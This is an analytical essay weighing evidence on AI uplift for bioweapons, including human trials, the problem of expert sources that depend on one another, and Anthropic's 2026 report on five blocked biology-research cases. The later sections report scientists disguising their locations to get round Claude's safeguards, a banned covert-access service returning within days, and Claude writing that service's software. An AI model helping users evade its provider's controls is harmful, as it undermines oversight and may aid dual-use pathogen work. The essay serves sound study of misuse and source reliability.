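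The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed more than 100 national security experts, and the results came out in September 2026. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that 70% thought AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. That figure combines a claim about the present with a forecast, so it does not show how many thought AI already increases the risk. National security experts may know a lot about potential attackers, but few of them are likely to have tested a model. Many probably based their answers on what companies and testers had published.

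### Trials with people

The most important evidence on the other side is the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which the non-profit Active Site ran in summer 2025. Only 5–7% of the novices in each group completed the core tasks, and AI gave no significant advantage. The models' safety classifiers were switched off, so those filters do not explain the result.

AI did seem to help with some of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% kept human cells growing, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. But when participants assembled pieces of DNA, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

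The trial by Hong and colleagues is fairly good evidence against a large benefit to novices from AI, but weak evidence against a moderate one. Only nine people succeeded, and a trial with so few successes can easily miss a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial would therefore have found no significant benefit 27% of the time if AI had tripled the odds, compared with at least 95% of the time if AI made no difference. The likelihood ratio is about 27/95, so someone who had thought a tripling and no effect equally likely should now give the tripling a probability of about 22%. For a doubling, the ratio is 64/95, and the probability falls only from 50% to about 40%.

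*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used the internet alone. Three people in the AI group and one in the internet group succeeded on their first attempt. With groups this small, chance alone would give the AI group a lead at least that large about a quarter of the time.

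The researchers report final totals of four successes with AI and three in the internet group, which had no AI. But they also write that only one more person in the internet group succeeded on the second attempt, which would make its total two. Staff helped anyone who got stuck, so neither total measures what novices could do unaided. While designing the study, the team tried a version of ChatGPT that could use video and speech, and it repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

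SecureBio and the company Scale AI found a much larger effect when the work was all on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems, some for up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range from 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, which suggests that the novices weren't using them as well as they could have. The sample was small, and just ten people did six of the eight sets of tasks.

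In the newest trial, reported in the AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), novices spent five hours planning how to reconstruct a virus, using either Reflection's own Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help. The trial was small, one participant's result was an outlier, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. It also had no internet-only group, so it could not measure uplift in the usual sense.

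| Study | AI models | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos pilot | o1, from 2024 | 10 novices in a laboratory | Too small to tell |
| RAND conversations | Three models from 2024 | Accuracy of instructions | Judged able to guide a user |
| Active Site trial | Leading models of mid-2025 | 153 novices in a laboratory | No significant benefit on core tasks |
| Scale AI and SecureBio trial | Leading models of mid-2025 | 57 novices on a computer | About four times as accurate |
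| SecureBio's tests for OpenAI | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, from 2026 | The models alone | Beat experts on knowledge tests |
| Reflection's trial | Beam and Kimi K3, from 2026 | Novices writing plans | No material help |

Both laboratory studies used models that were out of date by late 2026. Chan and colleagues, writing that September, still relied on Active Site's trial for much of what they said about hands-on work. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. Older reassurances are even more out of date. A US government commission on biotechnology concluded in January 2024 that AI added no meaningful risk beyond the internet, and Peppin and colleagues concluded the same that December, but both were assessing models that existed before o3.

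### Knowledge, laboratory skill, novices and experts

The Active Site trial found no significant benefit from AI, while the Scale AI trial found a fourfold benefit, even though they used many of the same models. The results are compatible because the Active Site trial measured whether novices could do laboratory work, and the Scale AI trial measured whether they could solve problems on a computer. Chan and colleagues draw the same distinction, concluding that AI mainly helps with digital tasks rather than physical ones.

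Novices and experts may also benefit differently from AI. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training may gain more than complete beginners, because they ask better questions and notice wrong answers. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, biologists with doctorates or similar expertise scored 0.64 out of 1 on written plans when they used AI and 0.37 when they had only the internet, though none of the plans was fully workable. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with trained scientists.

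Experts can agree that AI raises the risk of a biological attack but expect different attackers. The national security experts thought the main threat was that AI would lower the barrier for less-skilled people and states. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about people who already had advanced skills. A safeguard against one kind of attacker might do little to stop the other.

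The role of tacit knowledge, skill that people learn through practice and struggle to put into words, is also disputed. Sceptics think it will continue to hold novices back. Brent and McKelvey think that words can convey more of it than sceptics suppose, and cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemistry to build a bomb. Active Site's results partly support each side. More than half of the novices without AI learned to keep cells growing, which many people thought required a mentor. But novices found the DNA and virus tasks considerably harder than experts and pilot tests had suggested.

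### How the sources are connected

SecureBio's tests are the most obvious link between the sources. OpenAI has given SecureBio early access to its models, and Anthropic used one of SecureBio's tests to evaluate Claude Opus 4.6. At least five of the eight sets of tasks in the Scale AI trial came from SecureBio. If scores on its questions overstate how useful a model would be in practice, all of these sources will be wrong in the same direction.

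Some of the same people also worked on apparently separate projects. Jasper Götting of SecureBio helped create the virology test, co-wrote the Scale AI study and sat on the committee that adjudicated Active Site's trial. Moritz Hanke, one of the seven experts who read chatbot transcripts for the New York Times, was also on that committee, and Jens Kuhn, another of the seven, was on the trial's advisory board. Alex Kleinman, one of the trial's three lead authors, also worked with SecureBio on a benchmark. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that every AI agent tested on that benchmark beat the median expert at three biology tasks.

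Some of these connections go back to the 2023 dispute over open models. Kevin Esvelt, whose group ran the MIT experiments, co-founded SecureBio and had worked with Anthropic on evaluations, as he discloses in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025). Anjali Gopal, who led the second MIT experiment, later joined Anthropic, where several employees, including Gopal, helped Active Site. Lennart Justen, Gopal's co-author on that experiment, was on the adjudication committee for Active Site's trial.

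The AI industry also helped pay for the most reassuring large trial. Active Site's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board, and the researchers consulted their funders about the design but gave them no authority over it. Staff from six AI companies helped design or run the trial, as did people from SecureBio and RAND.

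RAND and the UK AI Security Institute also have ties to other groups studying these risks. Greg McKelvey, who co-wrote the RAND warning, had earlier co-written *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024), which described work at Los Alamos on an earlier OpenAI model. Two of his four co-authors on that article later helped Active Site or commented on its paper. The UK AI Security Institute provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*, and the Scale AI study and SecureBio both used the institute's testing software.

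Many of these sources are based on the assumption that the attacker has little training and wants to recreate a known virus. This is the least visible connection between them, and it may matter most. OpenAI's threshold mentions novices, Anthropic's 2025 threshold was for people with basic technical training, and Active Site and Reflection both recruited novices. If the real danger comes from skilled people, a model could pass all of these tests and still be dangerous, so a shared assumption can lead to false reassurance as easily as false alarm.

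Few people understand both virology and AI testing, so they inevitably meet on one another's committees, and this overlap doesn't suggest a conspiracy. They also did far more work of their own than the agencies that passed around Curveball's story. People from this same circle helped to produce and publish Active Site's disappointing result, which makes it less likely that they are biased towards warning of danger whatever they find. They could still share a technical mistake, such as reading too much into written tests.

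### The arithmetic of a shared flaw

Suppose four sources would each have a 90% chance of warning if a danger were real and a 30% chance if it weren't, and an outsider initially thinks the danger is 10% likely to be real. Each warning is three times as likely if the danger is real, so if the sources are independent, all four warnings together are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81, times as likely. This raises the outsider's odds from 1:9 to 81:9, a probability of 90%.

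Now add a 20% chance that the sources share a flaw that would make all four warn whether or not the danger is real. They might all rely on a test that badly overstates what a model can do, for example. The chance that all four warn is then:

- if the danger is real: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9⁴ = 72.5%
- if it is not real: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3⁴ = 20.6%

The ratio falls from 81 to about 3.5, and belief rises to just 28%. Four warnings are now only slightly stronger evidence than one warning from a source known to be free of the flaw.

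Adding more sources of the same kind can never raise the ratio above 5. If the danger is real, the chance that they all warn is at most 100%. If it isn't real, the chance is at least 20%, because the flaw alone would make them all warn that often. Dividing 100 by 20 gives a ratio of 5, which would raise belief to about 36%, but with these figures the ratio stays below 5.

| Sources, all warning | Ratio if independent | Belief | Ratio with a possible shared flaw | Belief |
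|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 25% | 2.1 | 19% |
| 2 | 9 | 50% | 3.1 | 26% |
| 3 | 27 | 75% | 3.5 | 28% |
| 4 | 81 | 90% | 3.5 | 28% |
| 10 | 59,049 | over 99.9% | 2.4 | 21% |

Beyond three sources, further agreement counts slightly against the claim. Each source would miss a real danger 10% of the time, so without the flaw, all ten would notice a real danger only about 35% of the time. When nobody dissents, the outsider has more reason to suspect that something other than the danger is making them agree.

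A warning from a different kind of source raises belief much more. If a fifth source has the same 90% and 30% figures but could not share the flaw, its warning multiplies the ratio of 3.5 by 3 and raises belief from 28% to 54%. For a claim that rests mostly on written tests, a laboratory trial with current models could be such a source.

The result also depends heavily on the 20% chance of a shared flaw, which is only an illustration. If the chance were 5%, the ratio for four warnings would be about 12 and belief would reach 56%. Outsiders can't calculate this chance, but they can adjust their estimate as they learn who used whose tests.

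Ignoring dependence leads to absurd results. If the national security survey had 70 respondents who warned and 30 who didn't, each with the same 90% and 30% figures, treating them as independent would give a likelihood ratio of more than 100 million. An opinion survey can't justify that much confidence, especially when its respondents had probably read many of the same reports.

### Whether numbers count

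Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give experts who depend on one another. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says, and calls such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector". Once the guru has spoken, each follower is certain to agree whether the claim is true or false. Each follower's agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it adds no evidence to the guru's statement, however many followers there are.

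In *When Experts Disagree* (2006), David Coady replies that this principle does not always hold. A follower who knows little about a subject may still be good at judging whom to trust, and then the follower's choice of expert is also evidence. Coady defends, with qualifications, giving weight to how many experts take each side. He recognises the danger of information cascades, in which people copy those before them and a large crowd ends up relying on the judgement of a few.

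Jennifer Lackey also thinks that the number of experts who agree can matter even when they aren't independent of each other. In *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013), she argues that experts who rely on a colleague usually still use their own judgement. They have reasons for trusting the colleague and would object if they noticed a mistake, whereas someone who would repeat anything the colleague said is hardly acting as an expert.

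The same arithmetic can illustrate her point. Suppose one source's warning raises belief from 10% to 25%, and a second expert then reviews that warning. If this expert would endorse a true warning 95% of the time and a false one 70% of the time, the endorsement has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 and raises belief to 31%. An endorsement from Goldman's follower would leave belief at 25%, and a warning from a fully independent source with a ratio of 3 would raise it to 50%.

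AI companies that use SecureBio's tests are closer to Lackey's experts than to Goldman's followers, because their scientists can compare the results with their own. The companies also have a reason to complain about a test that makes a model look too dangerous, since a high score may lead to expensive safeguards. The national security experts are harder to place. Most of them probably cannot check the biology, so their agreement is useful evidence mainly if, as Coady suggests, they are good at choosing whom to believe. Even agencies with long experience of judging sources can choose wrongly, as those that trusted Curveball did.

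Even careful experts miss mistakes they don't know to look for. A scientist at OpenAI might notice a badly worded virology question, but if scientists at every company assume a model that answers such questions well can also help someone in a laboratory, none of them will correct the others.

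## Anthropic's 2026 report on blocked biology researchers

Most of the AI companies' warnings rest on tests of what a model can do. On 10 September 2026, Anthropic instead published an account of what scientists had done with its Claude models. The account, part of a long report on misuse of its products, described five cases of research that could support the development of biological weapons. As far as Anthropic knew, no private company had published such evidence before. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries, saying that identifying them could expose them to harm. It said it was also withholding the names of the biological agents, although it named the virus or virus family in the first three cases.

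### The five cases

The first case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to do gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, on a mosquito-borne virus at a military research institute. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a service that gave covert access to AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude.

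In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. In the third, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The last two cases involved state-supported scientists who used Claude to design or redesign toxins and described their aims as largely medical.

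Anthropic stopped less of this work than the word "blocked" suggests. Its classifier caught the first grant application, but Claude later helped edit write-ups of the same research. The people behind the covert service regained access within days of their ban, and Claude wrote much of their software. The classifier barely interfered with the last three cases, largely because Anthropic built it to keep novices away from known weapons, and these were trained scientists working on new questions.

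### What Anthropic saw, inferred and did not know

Anthropic was well placed to know what happened on its own servers. It could read the messages, see which model answered them and tell that users had disguised their locations. But the account in the third case served more than a dozen unrelated customers, so someone had to judge which messages belonged together. The scientists' statements about themselves are also only their own claims. A draft application that mentions a military institute doesn't show what the institute had agreed to.

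Anthropic had to infer the researchers' links to states and armed forces, and those links vary widely. The first application pointed to a military institute but also suggested that the researchers were civilians. In the bird flu case, Anthropic mentions only a "credible institutional context". The third application came from a laboratory associated with a state, and the two toxin projects belonged to state research programmes. State support is a weak sign of anything sinister, because public money pays for much of the world's academic biology, including in the United States. According to an NBC News summary relayed by Common Dreams, a progressive news site, in each case Anthropic suspected a government or military tie, a deliberate effort to hide, or both.

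Some of the report's claims get stronger within a few paragraphs. Anthropic describes the bird flu work as a plan "in its very early phases" and infers from labels in the data that the researcher's group probably had samples of the virus. It then calls the case evidence of "active wet-lab research programs" that develop the materials for making more dangerous viruses. A plan and some labels don't establish that, though it might be true.

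Anthropic also gives no confidence levels for the biology cases, though it gives them elsewhere in the report. In the surveillance section, for example, it has "medium confidence" that a government contractor ran one Chinese operation. In the hacking section, it cites a July Microsoft report that described one group's methods, but it cites no outside account of the events in the biology cases. It does mention international assessments that raised concerns about toxin research in the country of the fourth case, but readers can't look these up without knowing the country.

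Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know what the scientists intended, writing that it does "not assert that they intended harm". It presented the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers regularly get around its controls to use Claude for research with both peaceful and harmful uses, and "not of the imminence of biological threats" that Claude is making worse. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a New York Times story by Volz, reports similar comments from Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team. Klein said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the military institute's research into a weapon, but found it concerning that a military institution was doing it.

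### Whether hiding is a sign of weapons work

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in the scientists' countries, so anyone there who wants to use it has to disguise their location, whether they study cancer or make weapons. The scientists' efforts to hide seem incriminating, but they are about equally likely in either case, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, makes a similar point in *Anthropic report*, a newsletter article by the physician Céline Gounder (2026). He accepts that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but says it could also come from scientists who want the best tools for their research and careers. In his view, all the viruses and toxins in Anthropic's report are existing public health threats, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself. He adds that the US military also sponsors infectious disease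 research to protect its troops. A second expert, whom Gounder doesn't name, thought the cases could involve legitimate researchers seeking the help their American and European colleagues already get.

Other details are stronger evidence than the disguised locations. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of research projects like these serve a weapons programme, and that 60% of those are at a military institute, compared with 15% of the rest. The likelihood ratio is then 4, so learning that a project is at a military institute raises the chance that it serves a weapons programme from 2% to about 7.5%. In the fifth case, the scientist told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. That is more suspicious than a disguised location because nobody needs to do it to use Claude, although a scientist might do it to protect unpublished work from rivals.

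A low starting figure seems reasonable. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, since a company that wanted only to alarm people would have left it out. But as Gounder points out, it did not report how many of the 35 were worrying. Readers can't estimate that number from the five published cases, because Anthropic chose its case studies for being notable and new.

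Anthropic argues that an innocent explanation should not be very reassuring. Skilled weapons developers hide their aims, and most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, thought their work was basic or defensive science. That history justifies caution, but the argument is risky. If a stated wish to do harm suggests danger and a stated wish to cure disease suggests skilful concealment, nothing in a conversation could lower the suspicion. American analysts made this mistake over Iraq's germ factories. Anthropic mostly avoided it by not claiming to know the scientists' intentions.

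Better evidence would come from outside the conversations. Koblentz would look at a researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations and funding, and any other sign that the country has an active weapons programme. Much of that may already be public, but nobody can look it up without the researchers' names. Anthropic had a decent reason to withhold them, since a false suspicion of weapons work could ruin someone's life. It could still share the names in confidence with a few specialists, much as Microsoft's group did with its toxin data.

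### What the two reviewers add

Two former officials, Andrew Weber and Susan Monarez, may have had that chance, since Volz reports that they reviewed the report before its release. Weber ran the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes under President Barack Obama and is now at the Council on Strategic Risks, a think tank. Monarez is a microbiologist who briefly directed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025.

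Weber and Monarez both went further than Anthropic. Weber called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Monarez said they supported concerns that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens. Anthropic had not called any of the scientists a weapons developer, and Klein had said the company didn't know.

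Weber might have learned something that the public has not, but Volz reports only that Weber and Monarez reviewed the report, not that they saw conversations, names or institutions. Weber might instead have combined the cases with what he already believed. He told Volz that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons. He may well be right, and may be relying on intelligence he read in office, but that doesn't connect any of the five scientists to those programmes. Anthropic has the conversations and still makes the weaker claim, so outsiders should prefer that claim unless Weber explains what else he knows.

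The endorsements have some value, because two people who know the field read the biology and apparently found nothing absurd in it. But Anthropic presumably chose who saw the report early, and was unlikely to pick people who dismiss the danger. If reviewers picked this way would praise a sound report 90% of the time and a weak one 70% of the time, each endorsement multiplies the odds that the report is sound by only about 1.3.

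Anthropic has allowed a more useful kind of review before. METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, assessed part of another Anthropic report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR stated which models its review covered, said it had no issues with how Anthropic had presented the available evidence, and criticised a gap in the argument. If Weber and Monarez had published a similar review, even a one-page one, outsiders would know whether the two had based their opinions on the evidence or only on Anthropic's description of it.

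### How the claim grew

The stronger claim about the biologists began in Anthropic's own report. Its introduction covers cases ranging from dating scams to missiles, and describes them all as operations in which "threat actors tried to use Claude for malicious activity". Much later, Anthropic writes that it does not assert that the biologists intended harm, which contradicts the introduction. The title of the bird flu case also implies that someone was already engineering the virus. A journalist in a hurry would have read the stronger claim first.

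News reports differed in how much doubt they kept about the researchers' purpose. The full headline of Fichten (2026), *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, for CBS News, described the purpose as "possible" weapons development, and Bettelheim and Owens quoted Anthropic's statement that the cases were not evidence of an imminent threat. The full headline of Barmann (2026), *Anthropic Says It Shut Down Several Efforts to Use Claude*, omitted that doubt and described efforts to "develop biological weapons". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* went further, stating in its first sentence that researchers had used the models to develop such weapons. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* attributed to Anthropic a claim much closer to Weber's.

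Some careful coverage also made the findings sound worse than they did in Anthropic's report. McPhillips's CNN story, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, had a cautious headline but reported that Anthropic had found about 35 research efforts with "potentially concerning activity". Anthropic had called most of them ordinary science. The story also quoted, among the biology cases, Anthropic's remark that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers. That remark is about hacking, and the biology cases involve people with years of scientific training. Gounder quoted the best criticism of the report but also wrote that the second scientist had spent weeks trying to make bird flu spread better between people. Anthropic had described plans to study how the virus adapts to mammals.

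Within a day, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, posted that the country was relying on AI companies to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction, according to Common Dreams. However, in the first case, Anthropic had blocked a request for help with a grant application.

Retellings exaggerated the safeguards as well as the danger. NBC wrote in its summary that Anthropic had blocked every attempt by the researchers in the first case, although Claude later helped with their write-ups. The word "thwarted" is wrong for the same reason. A reader of the headlines could conclude that foreign governments had tried to build weapons with Claude and that Anthropic had stopped them, but Anthropic had established neither. Like Curveball's hundred reports, all these articles go back to a single source.

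### Anthropic's stakes

Anthropic uses the cases to argue that the only safe way to offer its most powerful biological abilities is through trusted-user programmes, which check who someone is and where they work. It also wants AI providers to keep some record of what users do. Such rules would suit a company that already has the staff to vet customers, and they would make rivals with looser safeguards look irresponsible. Two days after the report came out, Amodei published an essay calling for continued limits on selling advanced chips to China, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). The report also helps the argument for those limits, because it describes foreign scientists who go to great lengths to use American AI.

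Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, for the Associated Press, noted that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, and that one of its researchers had resigned two days before the report came out over what he saw as irresponsible behaviour by AI companies. The resignation can't have prompted a 154-page report, though the company may have been glad to have one ready. The share sale is harder to interpret, because investors may like a company whose product seems powerful and security team seems alert, but they can also sue a company that misleads them.

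However, Anthropic also admitted things that a company would normally rather hide. It let a banned operator back in within days, and its model wrote code for a service built to get around its rules. These admissions were riskier than usual in September 2026 because the US government had shut down Anthropic's two newest models in June over fears that foreign actors could exploit them, according to AllSides' *Anthropic's latest models shut down amid 'national security' concerns* (2026). Anthropic therefore had little reason to invent a story about foreign scientists evading its controls, which makes it very likely that the evasion happened.

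The other admissions are weaker evidence than they seem, because they support the policy that Anthropic wants. If classifiers can't separate good toxin research from bad, customers need vetting, as Anthropic itself concludes. It also stresses that none of the biology cases involved its Fable or Mythos models, the ones at issue in June. That is probably true, since Anthropic's records would show which models were involved, but it is also what the company most needed officials to hear.

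Anthropic treats the bird flu case as a success for its safeguards. The researcher used only its weakest class of models, and Anthropic concludes that this was because of the protections on its better ones. But it doesn't mention any attempt to use a better model, and the researcher may have chosen the weaker ones because they are cheaper. Anthropic also describes Claude's help as mainly clerical, but that help included proposing and designing studies, which few scientists would call clerical. Its estimate of how much Claude helped is an opinion, because it never compares the scientist's progress with what they would have managed without Claude.

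Some critics think the whole report is advertising. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, a story in The National, Combs (2026) mentions accusations that AI companies spread panic to show off how powerful their models are, and quotes an X user's complaint that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified". The complaint is correct, but it applies equally to the parts that embarrass Anthropic. Boasting is also a poor explanation for the report, because the most impressive thing Claude did in the five cases was draft a grant application quickly.

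### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

A company is less likely to make false claims if someone can punish it for them. On 30 September, nearly three weeks after the report came out, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarises reports by CBS and ABC, the agency opened the inquiry that summer to look for unfair or deceptive acts, and such inquiries can end in civil penalties. In October the agency demanded documents about recent safety incidents, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). None of these accounts connects the inquiry to the biology cases.

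The agency has examined companies' statements about risk before. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, it demanded that OpenAI hand over everything the company had told the public about the limitations and risks of its products. An investigator with that power could compare Anthropic's published claims with its records, which no outsider can do.

How much this deters a company depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose a false statement would earn a company $10 million but cost it $200 million if investigators found out. Lying pays only if the chance of exposure is below 5%. The chance could easily be higher than that for a made-up account of what users typed, because investigators could check it against the logs. Exaggerating a suspicion about a military link carries almost no risk, since nobody can prove that the company wasn't suspicious. The inquiry therefore gives outsiders a little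 more reason to trust what Anthropic says it observed, but hardly any more reason to trust what it inferred.

Consumer law also punishes a company more for overstating its safeguards than for overstating a foreign threat, because the law protects customers and the first error harms them more directly. Fear of the agency could explain some of Anthropic's candour, because a company that admits its failures is harder to accuse of hiding them. But that fear could have shaped the September report only if Anthropic already knew about the inquiry, which isn't clear. It should have a stronger effect on whatever the company publishes next.

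### Confirmation and official responses

As of early December 2026, no government, rival AI company or research institution appears to have publicly confirmed any of the five cases. Anthropic said it had shared its findings on the first case with government authorities and the other AI companies affected. Those recipients could expose a false account, so their silence is reassuring, but only slightly, because they may have seen just a summary and officials rarely comment on such matters.

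China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering" four days after the report, but Castillo and Chan make clear that it was answering a question about Amodei's essay. The ministry was not denying the biology cases, and its complaint is not a sign that they happened in China. In the United States, the public response came mostly from people who already wanted regulation. Casar called for a ban on AI uses such as creating biological weapons. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for catching and publishing the cases, but pointed out that no US policy requires anyone to check leading models for biological risks of this kind. His point holds whether or not any of the five scientists was dangerous.

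### What to believe about each statement

The table grades the statements with the Admiralty code, in which A and 1 are the best grades and F means the source cannot be judged. Anthropic's letter grade varies between statements because the company knows much more about its own servers than about foreign laboratories. No statement gets a 1 without independent confirmation.

| Statement | Basis | Source | Information |
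|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists in blocked countries hid their location to use Claude | Observed | B | 2 |
| Claude helped with research that someone could misuse | Observed | B | 2 |
| Most of the scientists had some tie to a state | Inferred | C | 2 |
| Claude's help with the bird flu research was limited | Inferred | C | 3 |
| The safeguards work well where Anthropic designed them to | Partly observed | C | 3 |
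| The scientists were developing weapons (Weber) | Unknown | F | 4 |

An outsider can be about 95% sure of the first statement, because Anthropic had the records and good reason to wish it weren't true. They can be nearly as sure of the second, as long as "could misuse" is read in its broad sense, which covers a lot of ordinary virology.

Some tie to a state is also likely, at perhaps 85%, but mainly because so many scientists have one. The military link in the first case is less certain, since it depends on a draft application that also pointed to civilians. Anthropic's two favourable judgements about its own product are only plausible, because it can count only the attempts that were noticed.

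Weber's description deserves far less belief than his career might suggest. A few per cent seems a reasonable estimate of the chance that any one of the five scientists' work served a weapons programme, with a somewhat higher chance in the first case. Anthropic has given no evidence that would justify treating all five as weapons developers. Even a small chance matters when the research could make a virus more dangerous, and a well-meaning laboratory could release such a virus by accident. Anthropic could therefore be right to restrict this kind of help even if all five scientists were what they appeared to be.
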